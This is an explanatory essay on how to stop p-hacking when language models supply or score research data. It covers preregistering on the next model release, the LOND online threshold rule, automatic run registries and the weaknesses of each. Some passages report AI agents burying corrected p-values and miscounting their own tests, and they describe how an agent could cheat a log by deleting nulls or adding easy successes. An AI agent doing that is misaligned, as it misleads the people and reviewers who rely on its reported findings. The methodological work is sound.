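Preregistration depends on the data not existing yet, and this condition usually fails when a language model supplies the data. A researcher can privately search for a released model, prompt and settings that give the desired result, then register that combination as if it were untested. The timestamp is genuine, and a reader who repeats the experiment may well get the same answer, so neither check would reveal the earlier search.

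In June 2026, Thomas and colleagues proposed that researchers commit to running their confirmatory experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers settle the procedure using current models, then register it with a precise rule for which future models are eligible. They run the experiment on the first eligible model that any developer releases after the registration date.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written, and any experiment that found at least 3% AI-written counted as a hack. In the other, models read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day actually had fewer calories in about 50% of pairs, and a result of 53% or more counted as a hack. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, 17 of 23 hacks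 on the first question and 32 of 44 on the second failed on the next model, so the protocol would have blocked about 73% of all the hacks.

The researchers also registered their own experiment in March 2026, then waited for the next model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

The figure of 73% is hard to interpret because many of the "hacks" may have been luck that a repeat would not reproduce. In the food diary task, a model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% or more about 31% of the time. Of all usable combinations of model and settings, 24% crossed the threshold, while 27% of the hacks crossed it again on the next model (counted from the results that Thomas and colleagues report). Researchers who tuned their settings therefore did hardly better on the next model than if they had picked settings at random.

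The protocol should achieve this, but about one in four tests still gave a false positive because the threshold was so low. In the peer review task, 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold and 26% of hacks crossed it again, so some of the tuning carried over.

Thomas and colleagues say that a result of 59% would be significant at the usual level in the food diary task. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, both on the same model, and neither reached it on the next model. This is encouraging, but two cases are too few to show how well the protocol works against hacks that a careful reader would have believed.

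The protocol seems to preserve real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as the same model did in a repeat. The wait was also short, with a median of about ten days between a randomly chosen date and the next release. But ten days is long for an agent that runs dozens of experiments a day, so it would make sense to reserve the protocol for important findings.

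A researcher could still register many versions privately and reveal only the one that works. For four of the six models released after the March registration, at least one of the 11 combinations succeeded. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry blocks near-duplicate submissions and another makes registrations public after a delay. They hope for a public registry of all such experiments.

The protocol applies when a language model does the measuring, for example by scoring answers for flattery. It doesn't stop an agent from searching through scores that already exist.

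### Thresholds for a continuing stream of tests

Agents that test one idea after another need a rule for judging each result as it arrives. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the positive ones (the false discovery rate), but only once all the p-values are available. Online methods set a threshold for each test using only the results so far. One of the simplest, known as LOND, uses this rule:

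threshold for test t = q × wₜ × (1 + number of positive findings so far)

Here q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. The researcher fixes the weights wₜ in advance, and they must be positive and add up to no more than 1. In the example below, q is 5% and the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on.

| Test | p-value | Positive findings so far | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
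| 1 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.025 | Positive |
| 2 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.017 | Null |
| 3 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.008 | Positive |
| 4 | 0.040 | 2 | 0.0075 | Null |

The rule keeps the expected share of false positives among all findings at or below q. Suppose there have been two positive findings before test 4. The threshold for test 4 is then three times q × w₄, so the chance of a false positive is at most that amount. If one occurs, there are now at least three findings, so it makes up at most a third of them. Test 4 therefore adds at most q × w₄ to the expected share, and the contributions from all tests add up to at most q. This requires each p-value to be valid whatever happened in earlier tests, so it fails if agents keep testing the same data or choose their analyses after seeing the results.

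The log also has to be complete. Suppose the tenth agent in the opening example got a p-value of 0.02. If the log contains only that test, the threshold is 0.025 and the result passes. Including the nine null results that came first lowers the threshold to about 0.0005, and the result fails. An agent can also cheat by adding tests. For example, nine entries for effects already known to be real would raise the tenth threshold tenfold.

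Strict thresholds miss more real effects, even when a laboratory logs every attempt honestly. To get the false share down to 5% with a single fixed threshold, the laboratory that tests 1,000 methods would have to require a p-value below about 0.0024. It would then find about 41 of the 100 working methods and accept two useless ones, instead of finding 80 and accepting 45. An online rule would usually find fewer working methods, because it sets some thresholds before the laboratory knows how many effects are real.

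### Why agents' own counts are not enough

Some agents already try to correct for the number of tests they ran. In the simulated trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, three of the four agents applied such a correction to nearly all of their significant findings, and the fourth, Luna, did so for 58%. However, no agent gave the corrected p-value in the opening of the report for more than a quarter of its significant findings.

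The counts were erratic. On the minimum wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In 200 runs on shuffled versions of the same data, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252. Replay gave a corrected p-value of 0.053 for the original finding, so the agent's own correction was probably far too large.

In other cases such a correction could be too lenient, because the agent's count leaves out the analyses it would have run on different data, the problem Gelman and Loken raised. So when each agent chooses its next analysis after seeing the last result, even an accurate log of every test doesn't give the right number to correct for.

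### Automatic registries of every run

A registry is more reliable if the agent doesn't decide what goes into it. The software that assigns computing time could create an entry whenever a job starts and record the code, data, model, prompt and stated purpose. It would add the outcome when the job ends, even if it crashes, and nobody could delete the entry. The machines in the early "Robot Scientist" programme kept records of this general kind.

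Such a registry would have recorded the nine null results in the opening example. It would also remove a penalty for honesty that worries Kamitani and Shirakawa. An author who admits to trying 40 analyses may do worse in peer review than a competitor who tried just as many but mentions only one. The competitor would lose that advantage if the registry published both counts.

A registry would still miss some attempts. A researcher can do pilot runs on a private computer or another company's service, then move to the registered system once something works. If the registry shows 10 independent tests but the researcher ran 30 more privately, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 87%, not 40%. Company billing records might reveal large unregistered training runs, but a small pilot on an existing model costs too little to notice.

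Discarded prompts are even harder to track. A researcher might try twenty wordings of the grading instructions in an ordinary chat window and then register a job with the best one, so the registry would have no record of the other nineteen.

One job can also contain many attempts, because a script can fit hundreds of statistical models and print only the best. Recording every command and its output would capture most of these attempts, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a separate attempt, as with the blog post that Arcadia Impact's agents kept resubmitting. For reasons like these, Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend publishing a record that others can audit, with a description of how the researcher chose what to report. They would treat any count taken from that record as a lower bound.

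### Which corrections depend on honest logs

The table compares what each correction needs and how someone could defeat it.

| Correction | Does it need a complete log of attempts? | What it needs instead or as well | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | No | The data, the original prompt and the same agent | A person who revised the prompt or picked among runs |
| Negative control | No | The whole procedure, including how the researcher chose what to report | A hidden step, or a control that isn't truly free of the effect |
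| Preregistration | No, for a single planned test | New data and a detailed plan | Secret early access to the data, or many private plans |
| Preregistering for the next model | No | A precise rule for eligible models | Many private plans, or settings that work on most models |
| Online false discovery control | Yes | A valid p-value for each test | Deleted null results or added easy successes |
| Run registry | It is the log | Software that the researcher can't bypass | Private pilot runs and discarded prompts |

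Replay and negative controls are most useful when no log exists, since they measure how the procedure behaves rather than what it did on one occasion. But they require an honest account of the procedure. A researcher who conceals twenty discarded prompts can mislead someone who replays the agent as easily as someone who reads its log.

Lack of access may be as much of an obstacle to replays as dishonesty. An outsider who doubts a company's claim about its anti-flattery method can't replay the company's agent without the data, the prompt and the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. The company could run the replays itself, but then readers would have to trust that it reported them all.

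A new test on new data avoids most of these difficulties. If an independent group commits in advance to publishing the result of one well-powered test, that test has its ordinary false positive rate no matter how many attempts the company hid. The group should also write its own scoring script, so that it doesn't inherit bugs from the company's.
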